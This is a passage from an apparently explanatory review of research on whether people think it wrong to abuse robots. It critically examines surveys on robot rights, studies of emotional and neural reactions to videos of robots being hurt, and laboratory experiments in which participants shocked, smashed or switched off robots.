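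They then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which rights people tended to rate alike, and the rights fell into two groups. The thirteen "sociopolitical rights" included voting, owning property, fair wages, entering contracts and not being terminated. The six "robot rights" were energy, updates, developing new capabilities, processing data, a fair trial and freedom from abuse. Average support was 5.0 for the robot rights and 3.5 for the sociopolitical ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

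Participants' ratings of a robot's right not to be abused closely followed their ratings of its rights to energy and updates, and had almost no independent connection with their ratings of rights involving voting and property. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that participants thought of abuse as damage to somebody else's property. They also acknowledge that people may have read the robot rights as operating requirements. In that case, agreeing that a robot needs electricity and should not be abused would be like agreeing that a car needs oil and should not be driven into walls.

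If participants objected to abuse because they saw robots as property, the wrong is indirect, or their answer is not a moral judgement at all. But "abuse" is a strange word for neglecting a machine, and a machine does not need a fair trial to run, though a fair trial also fell into this group, less clearly. The property explanation is a guess, because nobody asked the participants why they objected to abuse.

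The article says that about 80% of people agreed that robots should have energy and updates, process data and not suffer abuse. This seems to be a rough total for people who favoured these rights taken together, since it matches the combined size of the two more favourable of the three participant groups described below (344 of 437 people, or 79%). De Graaf and colleagues give no separate percentage for abuse, so the figure can't be read as the share of people who think abusing a robot is wrong.

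### Reasons for rights, and doubts about feelings

De Graaf and colleagues also asked what would justify giving robots rights. For each of 21 features, participants supposed that robots had it and rated how convincing a reason it would be. These ratings also fell into two groups. The "compassion" reasons, such as having feelings, a conscience or the ability to feel pain, averaged 4.6. The "cognition" reasons, such as using language, learning and having memories, averaged 3.7. Looking humanlike was in the less convincing group.

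But participants doubted that robots would ever have the feelings they found most convincing. In the study by de Graaf and colleagues, they rated the capabilities of future robots at an average of 5.8 for interacting with the world, 4.0 for thinking and only 2.7 for feeling.

The researchers sorted the participants into three groups by their opinions. The table gives each group's average ratings.

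| | Optimists (99 people) | Middle group (245) | Sceptics (93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will be able to feel | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Robots should have the "robot rights" | 6.2 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Robots should have sociopolitical rights | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Compassion reasons are convincing | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The middle group contains over half of the participants and comes close to the combination this report examines. On average, its members doubted that robots would ever feel much, favoured a set of protections that included freedom from abuse, and opposed giving them votes and wages. These are group averages, so it is possible that few members gave all three answers. The sceptics opposed both kinds of rights, but opposed the sociopolitical ones much more strongly.

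De Graaf and colleagues then examined which beliefs and reasons went with which rights within each group:

- In the middle group, people who expected robots to have feelings were more willing to grant sociopolitical rights. Their support for the robot rights depended most on whether they expected robots to interact well. Expecting robots to have traits such as warmth and emotion, and finding compassion reasons convincing, also played a smaller part.
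- Among the optimists, support for the robot rights went only with expecting robots to interact well, and support for sociopolitical rights went mainly with expecting them to think well.
- Among the sceptics, both kinds of support went with expecting robots to think well and with finding the cognition reasons convincing. Compassion reasons also went with support for the robot rights.

In the middle group, belief in robot feelings went more clearly with support for votes and wages than with support for protection. This is a weak reason to doubt that support for protection depends on belief in feelings, because the robot rights include electricity and updates as well as protection from abuse. People can agree that a robot needs charging without believing that it has feelings, and answers about abuse alone might follow a different pattern.

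### The United States, Europe and Asia

There is little good evidence that people in the United States are warier of robots than people in Japan, though some people assume so. In the survey by de Graaf and colleagues, Americans were more likely than others to be optimists, Asians were more likely to be in the middle group, and Europeans were more likely to be sceptics. The researchers think it is too early to call this a cultural difference. The American sample had more people over 50, the Asian sample had more people under 30 and more graduates, and the researchers recruited the Asian participants through a different website.

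The survey by De Graaf and colleagues is also of little use for judging Japan. Of the 142 participants in the Asian sample, 124 came from China, South Korea or Singapore, so at most 18 can have been Japanese. They cite two earlier studies that did include Japan. MacDorman and colleagues (2008) found no strong differences between the United States and Japan. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) found Americans the most positive about robots, followed by the Japanese and then Europeans, but they studied attitudes to robots in general, which are different from views on whether it is wrong to abuse one.

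### How people imagine a robot as a victim

Ratings do not show what people have in mind when they agree that robots should not suffer abuse. For *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks asked 442 Americans to describe good or bad treatment of a robot in their own words. The sample roughly matched the US population by age, sex, race and politics. Each participant watched a video of a robot called Ray introducing itself. Ray looked humanlike, spider-like or plainly mechanical, depending on the participant, but always had the same voice and script. Participants then wrote short stories in which a person treated Ray well or badly in a particular way, for example with care, unfairness or oppression.

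In stories about harm, people most often described physical attacks, such as kicking Ray, breaking it or throwing it in the rubbish, with 131 mentions. Verbal attacks came next, with 54, including one participant's story of somebody calling Ray names "like can opener or microwave". In 51 cases, somebody treated Ray as an object, for instance by selling its parts for scrap.

Many stories about unfairness were about exclusion. In one, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks if they mean three. Others imagined a sign banning AI, or a boss who won't hire Ray because it is a machine. People also wrote about oppression, in stories where someone locks Ray in a room, forbids it to speak or forces it to work until its parts fail. So at least some adults can imagine a robot as the victim of treatment that rights to liberty or fair employment would forbid, even though most participants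 in the other surveys opposed such rights.

These wrongs seem to have come to mind less easily. Since Banks assigned the topics at random, about 110 people must have received each one. The three main themes in the stories about harm had 236 mentions in total, compared with 133 for oppression. The counts are only a rough guide, because one story could contain several mentions and Banks left out less common themes.

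Some of the harms participants described don't depend on Ray having feelings. In their stories, people broke the terms of Ray's warranty, fed it false data so that its analysis would fail, or covered its face so that it could not see. When its face is covered, Ray reports a camera fault or keeps trying until its battery dies. These acts interfere with what the robot is for, roughly as keeping a plant in the dark interferes with its growth. A person could see Ray as a victim in this sense without believing that it suffers.

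The stories cannot show how many people think a robot can really be a victim. The prompts already described the treatment as harmful or unfair, and the one about harm mentioned Ray's "physical, mental or emotional well-being". Banks also excluded answers that rejected the premise altogether, so the results leave out people who thought nobody can wrong a robot.

### When the question says that the AI can feel

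Some of the largest surveys on this subject ask about sentient AI, so participants must suppose that the AI can feel. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs one of them. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave of answers, from 1,232 American adults selected to represent the population. Of those with an opinion, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment, but only 48% agreed that they belong in the "moral circle", the set of beings that deserve moral consideration. Most participants also thought that AIs should be subservient to people.

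Two further waves in 2023 brought the total to 3,500 responses. That year, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect and 38% supported legal rights for it. If both percentages are of the same group, at least 33% of participants agreed about respect but did not support legal rights. The 2021 figure of 75% leaves out everybody who chose "no opinion", so the fall to 71% may not mean that people had become less concerned. If one participant in five had chosen "no opinion" in 2021, for example, only 60% of the whole sample would have agreed. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that moral concern for AI welfare rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but the summary gives no results from it.

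Support in 2021 also depended on what people would have to do for sentient AIs. Pauketat and colleagues found more support for safeguards for the AIs' well-being in research than for a rule against reprogramming them without their consent. Participants were more willing to ban the development of sentient AI than to ban using it for labour without its consent. People also saw AI as a threat to humans, so their support for a ban on development is not evidence of concern for the AIs.

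Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, also asked American adults how the law should treat an AI that can feel. *Should Robots Have Standing?*, an editorial on the collection that includes their article, reports that only about a third of participants were likely to support giving such an AI legal personhood and standing. Standing here means the ability to bring a case to court, not moral standing.

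People can want the law to protect something without wanting it to be a legal person. Animal cruelty laws, for example, protect dogs, which are not legal persons and cannot sue. The editorial's inference that most participants opposed legal protection for "intelligent artifacts" therefore may not follow from their answers. The participants were also judging a sentient AI, so their answers don't show what they think about machines in general.

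Both surveys are limited as evidence for this report because people answering a question about sentient AI have to imagine something that can feel. Objecting to its mistreatment is then no more puzzling than objecting to the mistreatment of a dog. The answers show that people will grant an AI respect while withholding legal rights from it, but not that they are concerned for something they believe feels nothing.

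The surveys show that disbelief in robot feelings cannot be the only reason people deny robots rights. Even when AIMS participants were asked to suppose that an AI could feel, most did not support legal rights for it. Some may have thought of the AI as they think of an animal, and others may have feared it. Participants who saw AI as more of a threat were also more likely to want it subservient.

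Lima and colleagues avoided the problem because their statements were about "robots" or "AI programs", in some cases described as "fully autonomous". De Graaf and colleagues also did not mention feelings in their questions about rights, although they did in their questions about reasons. But neither survey shows exactly how many people are concerned for robots without believing that they can feel. Lima and colleagues remark that electronic agents cannot feel pain, but they did not ask participants whether they agreed. De Graaf and colleagues asked about the feelings of future robots, not existing ones, and reported averages. To find out how many people hold both views, researchers would have to ask the same people whether one existing robot can feel, whether a particular act towards it is wrong and what rights it should have, and then publish how many gave each combination of answers.

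### Why the true level of support may be lower

The wording of a question can partly determine the answer. Calling an act cruel already condemns it, so a person who disagrees that robots should be protected from cruel treatment seems to be defending cruelty. The word "abuse" has the same problem. In AIMS, people opposed the torture and blackmail of sentient AIs, and Pauketat and colleagues wonder how much of this opposition came from the general meaning of those words. Shen avoided the problem by asking children about a particular act, hitting Momo. "Respect" is different because it can mean as little as politeness, so agreeing that something deserves it doesn't commit a person to much.

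Survey participants also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. In the study by Lima and colleagues, this tendency would have raised the ratings for all 11 rights, so it does not explain why people rated protection from cruelty above the rest. But that rating averaged only 0.17, where zero is neutral, so without the tendency to agree, participants might have been evenly divided or even slightly opposed. The survey is therefore much better evidence that people prefer protection from cruelty to the other rights than that most people want it.

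Participants may also have imagined robots far more advanced than any that exist. In Lima and colleagues' study, describing the robots or programs as fully autonomous raised ratings slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations before the cards and 0.17 after them. De Graaf and colleagues introduced their survey by mentioning technological advances and a debate about robot rights. Of their participants, 72% said they never or rarely encountered robots in daily life, and 61% chose one of two humanoid images as the picture closest to their idea of a robot.

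However, the kind of robot people had in mind seems to have made little difference. In that survey, the choice of picture was not significantly related to support for rights. Lima and colleagues likewise found that overall support was about the same for robots as for AI programs, which have no body. These results are hard to reconcile with Shen's study, in which Momo's body made a large difference, though the children in that study had met Momo and the adults in the surveys were only rating sentences.

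Many adults probably answered these questions with robots from films and the news in mind. In the 2021 AIMS data, people who had seen or read more about robots and AI, including science fiction, generally gave sentient AIs more moral consideration. Owning a robotic or AI device made no significant difference.

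## How people react to seeing a robot hurt

People answering a survey question about cruelty to robots have to imagine both the robot and the cruelty. Some researchers have instead shown people a particular robot while someone beats, kicks or insults it, and then measured their bodily reactions or asked what they felt and thought. They mostly use videos, because breaking robots is expensive and ethics boards would not let them harm a human volunteer for comparison.

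### A tormented toy dinosaur

One of the best-known of these experiments used a robot that does not look human. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people two videos of Pleo, the robot dinosaur that Severson used in her research with children. In one video, a person stroked and fed Pleo while it purred and babbled. In the other, a person choked and beat it while it made crying and choking sounds. The study had 40 participants according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, or 41 according to The American Scholar's *empathy for inanimate objects*.

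Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a common sign of physical arousal, was higher during the violent video than during the friendly one. After the violent video, participants also reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and they expressed concern for the robot. Participants who had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen it. People evidently don't need to know a robot to feel sorry for it, though ten minutes gave the first group little time to become attached.

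No one in this experiment watched a human victim, so it did not measure how reactions to robots and people differ. No one watched an attack on a silent object either, so some of the arousal may have come from the sound of crying, which is unpleasant whatever makes it.

### A person, a robot and a green box

The same team then ran a brain-scan study. *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, 2013) describes it briefly, and a 2014 article describes it more fully. Fourteen people watched videos while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains, which increases where the brain is more active. In the videos, somebody treated a person dressed in green, a small green robot or a green box either affectionately or violently.

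Watching videos of violence towards the robot and towards the person produced similar activity in participants' limbic structures, which play a part in emotion. Rosenthal-von der Pütten told IEEE Spectrum, in *brain scans show humans feel for robots*, that her team had expected considerably weaker responses to the robot. But when the researchers compared the two videos directly, they found a difference, which they interpret as greater distress and concern for the person. Participants' reports of their own feelings agreed with this. The researchers found no difference between robot and person when the treatment was affectionate.

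A sample of 14 is too small to estimate reliably how much more people responded to the human victim. A sample that small can also miss a real difference, so the result for the affectionate videos is only weak evidence that people responded equally to the human and the robot.

Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, used scalp electrodes to record the brain waves of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands. Some pictures showed a painful situation, such as a knife cutting a finger, and others showed a harmless one. The researchers focused on the P3, a brain wave that typically appears a few hundred milliseconds after a person sees something that holds their attention.

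In the earlier part of the wave, which the review *Can You Activate Me?* places at 350 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appears, painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones only when the hand was human. In the later part, they did so whether the hand was human or robotic.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that empathy starts more weakly for robots, but their statistics only partly support this. Pain could raise the response to human hands by just enough to be significant and the response to robot hands by slightly too little, even if the two effects were almost the same size. Showing that the effects differ requires testing the difference itself, and in this study that test fell just short of significance.

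The results may also depend on which pictures and videos researchers use. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* that earlier brain research used a limited range of humans and robots.

### Why these responses do not reveal beliefs

People's bodies can react to how things look and sound despite what they believe. A woman's palms may sweat during a horror film although she knows that the blood is paint, and a man on a glass floor high above a street may be frightened although he fully trusts the glass. People can also pity R2-D2, a robot in *Star Wars*, without believing that he exists. The psychologist Arvid Kappas, who had no part in the brain-scan study, told IEEE Spectrum that the result was not surprising, since everybody understands reacting strongly to somebody smashing R2-D2 with a sledgehammer.

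It is also hard to tell from brain activity which emotion a person has. The limbic structures are active in many emotional states, so a viewer whose scan shows activity there might pity the robot, be angry with the attacker or dislike the noise. None of the measurements shows whether the viewer thinks the robot feels anything, whether they think the attack was wrong, or whom they think it wronged.

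A participant who says she felt sorry for a robot dinosaur might only be trying to seem kind. But few people can sweat on purpose, so the skin-conductance results show that the sympathy people report for robots is probably more than politeness.

### Robots with more and less humanlike bodies

Riek and colleagues (2009), in *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, reported that people feel more empathy for more humanlike robots. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, describe this relationship as strong and linear, and asked whether it holds for robots that people find unsettling. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people like robots more as they become more humanlike, except that robots that are nearly but not quite human seem eerie. If eeriness also makes people less willing to protect a robot, the nearly human ones should get the least sympathy.

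Yang and colleagues recruited 201 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each watched one of three publicly available videos, chosen at random and lasting about 35 seconds. Software examined their faces through a webcam, and afterwards they rated their feelings and answered questions in their own words. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Spider | Two-Foot | Unitree |
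|---|---|---|---|
| Type of robot | Mechanical, with several legs | Two-legged | Humanoid |
| What people did to it | Broke its legs one by one | Kicked and pushed it so that it fell | Hit, shoved and taunted it |
| How humanlike it seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

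People who watched either of the more humanlike robots reported moderately more anger than people who watched the spider, by about 0.6 standard deviations in each case. The video accounted for about 8% of the variation in anger, so people who watched the same one still differed a great deal.

Yang and colleagues' figures show that only one of the two humanlike robots, Two-Foot, provoked significantly more guilt than the spider. They report that the Unitree did too, but its difference from the spider could be due to chance.

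The researchers put the most weight on viewers' facial expressions. Two-Foot drew the most angry faces, and viewers also found it the eeriest, so the researchers argue that a nearly human appearance strengthens the urge to protect a robot. However, viewers did not rate Two-Foot as significantly less humanlike or significantly eerier than the Unitree, although they did rate it higher on a related scale for sending shivers down their spines. Angry faces were also rare. The average across all three videos was 0.16 per viewer, so at least 84% of viewers made none. A few expressive people, or a few errors by the software, could have produced the whole pattern.

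### What the viewers wrote

The written answers are more useful because they show what people think when they feel sorry for a machine. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quotes many more.

Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper almost certainly reports the same experiment as their 2025 paper, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. Both papers have 201 participants, 107 men and 93 women, with an average age of 43.60 and a standard deviation of 11.86. The humanness ratings of the three robots are identical, and so are the overall average for anger (3.77) and its standard deviation (1.91). Two separate samples would not match to two decimal places on all of these. Yang and colleagues do not mention the overlap, and in 2026 they list their 2025 paper among the earlier studies that agree with their results.

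Many viewers of the spider were just curious. One wondered how many legs it could lose and still move, and another assumed that the people were testing whether it could adapt. Others were embarrassed to feel pity for it. "I did irrationally feel bad for it," one wrote. Another said of the treatment, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain."

That second viewer felt sympathy without condemning anyone. Others, who had watched the humanlike robots, condemned the act but denied that the robot could feel. One wrote that it "seemed cruel, although it is still a machine, without feelings". Another thought it "felt wrong even if it isn't human". The surveys in the last section could not provide answers like these, from individual adults about a particular robot.

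The reasons people gave for condemning the act were often about the people in the video. One participant thought that anyone who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to treat people badly too. Another called it a moral failing to bully something that cannot fight back. A third felt "ashamed to be a part of the human race". All these answers could hold even if the act did not wrong the robot itself.

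Other viewers wrote about the robot itself. One called the Unitree video "totally wrong and akin to torturing an animal", and another thought that the robot should be able to defend itself or that the attackers should face criminal charges. One participant disagreed, arguing that nobody would protect a toaster and that a toaster that looks like a human being is "still a toaster".

People's views on legal protection also differed from their views of the attack. Yang and colleagues describe one group of 68 people who had watched the Two-Foot or Unitree video and who gave relatively high importance to loyalty, authority and purity in a questionnaire about moral values. About 40% of them supported some legal protection for robots and about 60% opposed it, though many had found the video upsetting or thought badly of the attackers. Viewers of the spider video with quite different moral values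 agreed that ordinary property law was enough.

For most of the answers, Yang and colleagues give quotations but don't say how many people gave each answer. For example, some viewers pitied the spider and thought this irrational, but we don't know whether they were few or many.

### Different acts as well as different robots

The three videos differ in both the robot and what people did to it. The spider robot was damaged the most, yet viewers of that video were the least angry. Breaking off a robot's legs one at a time can look like an engineering test, and several viewers took it for one. In the other two videos, people laughed as they kicked and pushed the robot, which looks like bullying. Viewers might have been just as angry at someone who laughed while kicking the spider robot. Researchers would have to show the same act against each robot to separate the effect of the robot's body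 from that of the act.

The 2025 article also describes the third robot inconsistently. Yang and colleagues call it "fully humanoid" when describing their method, but animal-like and four-legged when discussing the written answers. Unitree makes both kinds. The 2026 paper identifies the robot as a G1, the model in the Shenzhen kicking video, and two viewers said it resembled a human, so "four-legged" is probably a mistake.

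The mistake affects the interpretation because Yang and colleagues attribute the viewers' comparisons with animals to the robot's animal-like shape. A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire asked people how they would have reacted if the victim had been an animal.

*Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) made a cleaner comparison by using a single robot, the humanoid Atlas. The 559 American participants first read that the robot was either a simple tool or able to think and feel. They then watched one of two 50-second videos. In one, Atlas put boxes on a shelf and walked about. In the other, a man kept pushing a box out of its reach with a hockey stick and finally knocked the robot to the ground. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how empathic, softhearted and compassionate they felt.

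| What participants had read | Peaceful video | Violent video |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can think and feel | 2.31 | 3.54 |
| The robot is a simple tool | 2.39 | 3.34 |

The violent video raised compassion by about a point on a five-point scale, even among people who had just read that the robot was a tool. Grundke and colleagues excluded anyone who could not remember which description they had read, so inattention does not explain the result. Part of the effect may come from Atlas failing at its task only in the violent video, since people can feel sorry for anyone who keeps dropping things. The size of the effect also depends on the materials. In a second experiment with 396 people, where the videos themselves portrayed the robot as having a mind or not, the violent versions raised compassion by only about 0.3 points.

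Feeling compassion for a robot is different from condemning the person who hurts it. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) asked about both in *I saw it on YouTube!*, using videos published by Boston Dynamics. Some participants saw a person hit or push either Atlas or the four-legged, doglike Spot as the robot tried to do something. These participants rated the person's behaviour from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right).

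The average rating was 3.13 for the attack on Atlas and 3.91 for the attack on Spot, where 4 is the midpoint, so people mildly condemned the treatment of Atlas and were almost neutral about Spot. This is far from the outrage such videos provoke on social media, perhaps because people with strong feelings are the ones who comment. The difference between the two robots was only just significant, and was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' gender. Participants also thought the Atlas in the violent video deserved more compassion and protection than Spot, although they had not judged Atlas to be more conscious.

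### An insulted robot and an insulted computer

In a few experiments, people have watched the mistreatment in person. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which groups of three or four students and other library visitors imagined that they had survived a shipwreck and had to agree on five items to take in the lifeboat. An extra member of each group, who was secretly working for the researchers, read out the group's choices to a machine that was supposed to record them. The machine was Nao, a small humanoid robot, in some groups and a laptop showing a similar face in others. A hidden operator controlled both.

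The machine always got the third and fifth answers wrong and apologised. In half the groups, the man responded neutrally. In the other half, he rolled his eyes, spoke slowly, as if to someone dim, and said things like "This robot is stupid". He never touched the machine. Carlson and colleagues used answers from 80 people, with 20 in each of the four conditions.

People who saw a man insult a robot felt more sympathy for it than others felt for an insulted computer. They also reported more mistreatment when the researchers defined it as behaviour "meant to damage, insult, or belittle another". But when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about whether the man had mistreated the machine, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

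The definition makes the better result hard to interpret, because a participant can agree that the man meant to belittle the robot without thinking that he did anything wrong. Carlson and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether people found the treatment acceptable. Participants also felt only mild sympathy, which the researchers attributed to the abuse being brief.

The robot differed from the computer in more ways than having a body. When Nao apologised, it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears, which the laptop could not do. Their voices also differed, and participants were much less familiar with robots than with computers. Of the people who saw the robot insulted, 75% were women, although Carlson and colleagues found no difference between men's and women's answers in the robot groups.

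People in the same session saw the same performance and may have affected each other's reactions, but the researchers analysed the 80 answers as independent. Each condition contained only about six groups of three or four people, so the results are less certain than they look.

Still, they agree with what Shen found when she compared Momo with and without a body. People seem to see something as a victim more easily when it has a body.

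### The same abuse of a robot and a human

Participants judged identical acts against a robot and a human being in only one of the experiments with adults, reported in *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020). This was possible because of a hoax video, released in 2019 by the video company Corridor Digital, in which engineers torment an Atlas robot until it turns on them. An actor had played the robot, and the company had then replaced him with a computer-generated Atlas. It gave both versions to Bartneck and Keijsers, who cut each into 16 short clips.

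Fourteen clips showed abuse, ranging from insults such as "You are completely useless!" to kicks and gunfire. Some participants watched the robot being abused, and others watched the actor. They rated each clip from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required), with 2 meaning unacceptable, 3 frowned upon and 4 discretionary. The researchers recruited 166 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded 39 who had seen the video before or thought it looked unrealistic.

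The average rating was 2.40 for abuse of the human and 2.53 for abuse of the robot, which was not a significant difference. Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that people considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. With all 166 people included, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61, and the difference was closer to significance (p = 0.076). In both cases, the real gap could be as large as about 0.4 of a step, but probably not much larger.

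There are good reasons to doubt that people think the two are equally bad. The average rating for the human victim is strangely lenient, between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", even though the clips included somebody firing a gun at him. Viewers may have guessed that an actor who moved stiffly and survived being shot was in no danger. Of the 34 people excluded for finding the clips unrealistic, 23 had watched the human version, and some of those who remained probably had milder doubts. If viewers thought they were watching a performance, their ratings don't show how they judge real violence against a person.

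Each participant also rated only one kind of victim. People adjust words like "unacceptable" to whatever they are judging, just as a "large" mouse is much smaller than a "small" horse. Someone who calls it unacceptable to kick a robot may be thinking of how people should treat expensive equipment, and might answer very differently if asked to compare it with kicking a man. Kahn and colleagues asked the same children about both a person and Robovie, and far more of them objected to shutting the person in the closet than to shutting Robovie there.

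In the last two clips, the victim fights back, and here the ratings differed clearly, averaging 3.74 when the human fought back and 2.99 when the robot did. Participants thought the robot's response was more abusive, though the movements were the same, and that perception statistically accounted for the whole difference in ratings. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may give robots the same protection from harm as humans but not the same right to defend themselves. They compare this to the 15-year-olds in the Robovie study, many of whom objected to harming the robot but very few to selling it. They also mention that viewers may have found a fighting robot more threatening, or may expect robots to be more rational than people.

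Bartneck and Keijsers also conclude from the last two clips that people condemned the abuse because they saw the robot as humanlike. They argue that if participants had simply disapproved of violence, they would have judged the robot and the human alike when each fought back. But someone can disapprove of bullying, whatever the victim, and also believe that a machine should never attack people. That person would give the same pattern of ratings without seeing the robot as humanlike. Participants also rated how much of a mind the victim had, which might have helped settle the question, but Bartneck and Keijsers report no results from those ratings.

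## What people do when asked to hurt or switch off a robot

In laboratory studies, researchers have asked people to shock, smash, shake and switch off robots, and recorded whether they did it and how long they took. Refusing to hurt a robot in this setting is harder than telling a survey that robots deserve protection from cruelty, or rating a video of robot-kicking as unacceptable. The participant has usually accepted money to take part, an experimenter is waiting, and saying no is awkward and might spoil the study.

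Both obedience and hesitation are easy to misread. Participants may obey despite objecting, because people often do things they think are wrong when somebody in charge tells them to. A participant who hesitates may only be wondering whether she heard correctly.

### A robot in place of Milgram's learner

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments told participants to teach someone word pairs and to punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in pain and eventually begged to stop. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) put a robot in the actor's place.

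In *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008), twenty students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven each faced a robot that could make facial expressions and shake its arms. The experimenter said it had a new learning program that was sensitive to electricity. Participants had to shock the robot after every mistake, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time, up to 450 volts, even if the robot refused to go on. As the voltage rose, the robot shook harder, asked them to stop and said the shocks were hurting it. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

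All 20 participants went to 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers copied, in which the learner was close to the participant. Bartneck and Hu report that the Eindhoven participants showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to.

Even if 14% of people would refuse to go to the end, a group as small as 20 would contain no refusers about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). But 14% is far below the 60% who stopped before the end when the learner was a person. The comparison is rough, since Milgram's participants were Americans tested some forty years earlier, and people at a Dutch university may have recognised the experiment. These differences are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

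The result does not show that the participants thought it was fine to hurt the robot, just as Milgram's experiment does not show that 40% of people see nothing wrong with electrocuting a stranger. The Eindhoven participants had an excuse that Milgram's did not, because an experimenter can permit damage to his laboratory's robot but not the electrocution of a man who is begging to stop. Some Eindhoven participants may also have assumed that the laboratory would not let strangers ruin its robot.

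Mel Slater and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a virtual character, and the participants knew that nothing real was happening. According to Bartneck and Hu, six of the 23 people who could see the character stopped before the maximum shock, whereas everyone gave it when the character was hidden. The six may have stopped because the scene upset them, but they show that people can refuse to hurt something without believing it is a real victim.

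### A robot cat that asks to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, asked people to switch off a robot that begged them not to. The robot, called the iCat, is 38 centimetres tall and has a catlike face that can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. Participants spent eight minutes with it playing Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden code of colours. A hidden operator made the iCat either polite or pushy, and its suggestions were either good or poor. Before the game, participants had read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality.

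When the experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch off the iCat, it began to plead. They switched it off by turning a dial, and its speech slowed down as they turned it. According to Bartneck and colleagues, each participant was alone with the iCat, nobody repeated the instruction, and anyone could have left the robot on. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* instead says that an observing scientist forced them to switch it off. Bartneck and colleagues analysed 38 of the 49 participants, excluding the rest because of a software fault and other irregularities. All 38 switched the robot off.

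The table gives the average number of seconds between the instruction and the moment when the dial reached "off".

| | Polite iCat | Pushy iCat |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 | 11.8 |

Turning the dial took only one or two seconds on average, so nearly all the delay came before people began to turn it. The radio station KAZU (2013) reports that before turning it, some people told the robot they were sorry but had to switch it off, and then still didn't. One woman said yes, then no, then said she would switch the robot off, but left it on a while longer.

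Each average comes from only eight or eleven people, and the times for the polite, helpful iCat varied so much that a few slow participants could have raised its average a good deal. The times also included the iCat's pleading, so people spent some of the delay listening. Since the iCat pleaded with everyone, there is no way to tell from the experiment how much difference the pleading made.

Bartneck and colleagues inferred from participants' hesitation that they saw the clever, polite iCat as more alive, but did not ask them whether it was alive. The researchers reasoned that switching off a robot would not matter to somebody who did not see it as alive to some degree, and Bartneck later told Popular Science that people see robots as "somewhat alive". But people also hesitate before deleting a saved game that took them months, without thinking the game is alive. Participants had read that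 the iCat's memory would be permanently lost, and they could have thought that was a pity even if they did not see the iCat as alive.

### Hammers and mallets

After the shock experiment, Bartneck and Hu worried that 450 volts might have been too mild a test, since people might have gone further if they could. They asked 25 design students to take a hammer and destroy a Crawling Microbug, a cheap little robot that moves towards light. Each student guided one with a torch for three minutes. The researchers had adjusted some bugs to follow the light well and others badly.

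A laptop then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed over a hammer and told the student to kill the robot so that it could not pass on its genes to the next generation. He repeated the order to anyone who hesitated, and would have stopped after three refusals. The students damaged all 25 robots and broke at least one piece off 17 of them.

Some students disliked destroying the robot. One did not want "to kill the poor boy", another said the robot was innocent, and a third called the act inhumane. In the few recordings with sound, almost everyone giggled or laughed. Bartneck and Hu compare this to the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants. The students may have been nervous, but they may also have found it funny to be handed a hammer and told to stop a toy robot from reproducing.

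The students hit the less capable bugs about three times as often as the more capable ones. They may have been more reluctant to destroy an intelligent robot, but the number of blows is a poor measure of reluctance. As Bartneck and Hu point out, a student may hit a robot once, hard, to spare it suffering, while a student who hates the task may tap it many times. The students may also have thought that the more capable robots cost more. People would hesitate longer to smash a Fabergé egg than a chocolate one because it is more valuable, though neither egg can suffer. The researchers had meant to time the students' hesitation, but the camera recorded no sound for two-thirds of the students.

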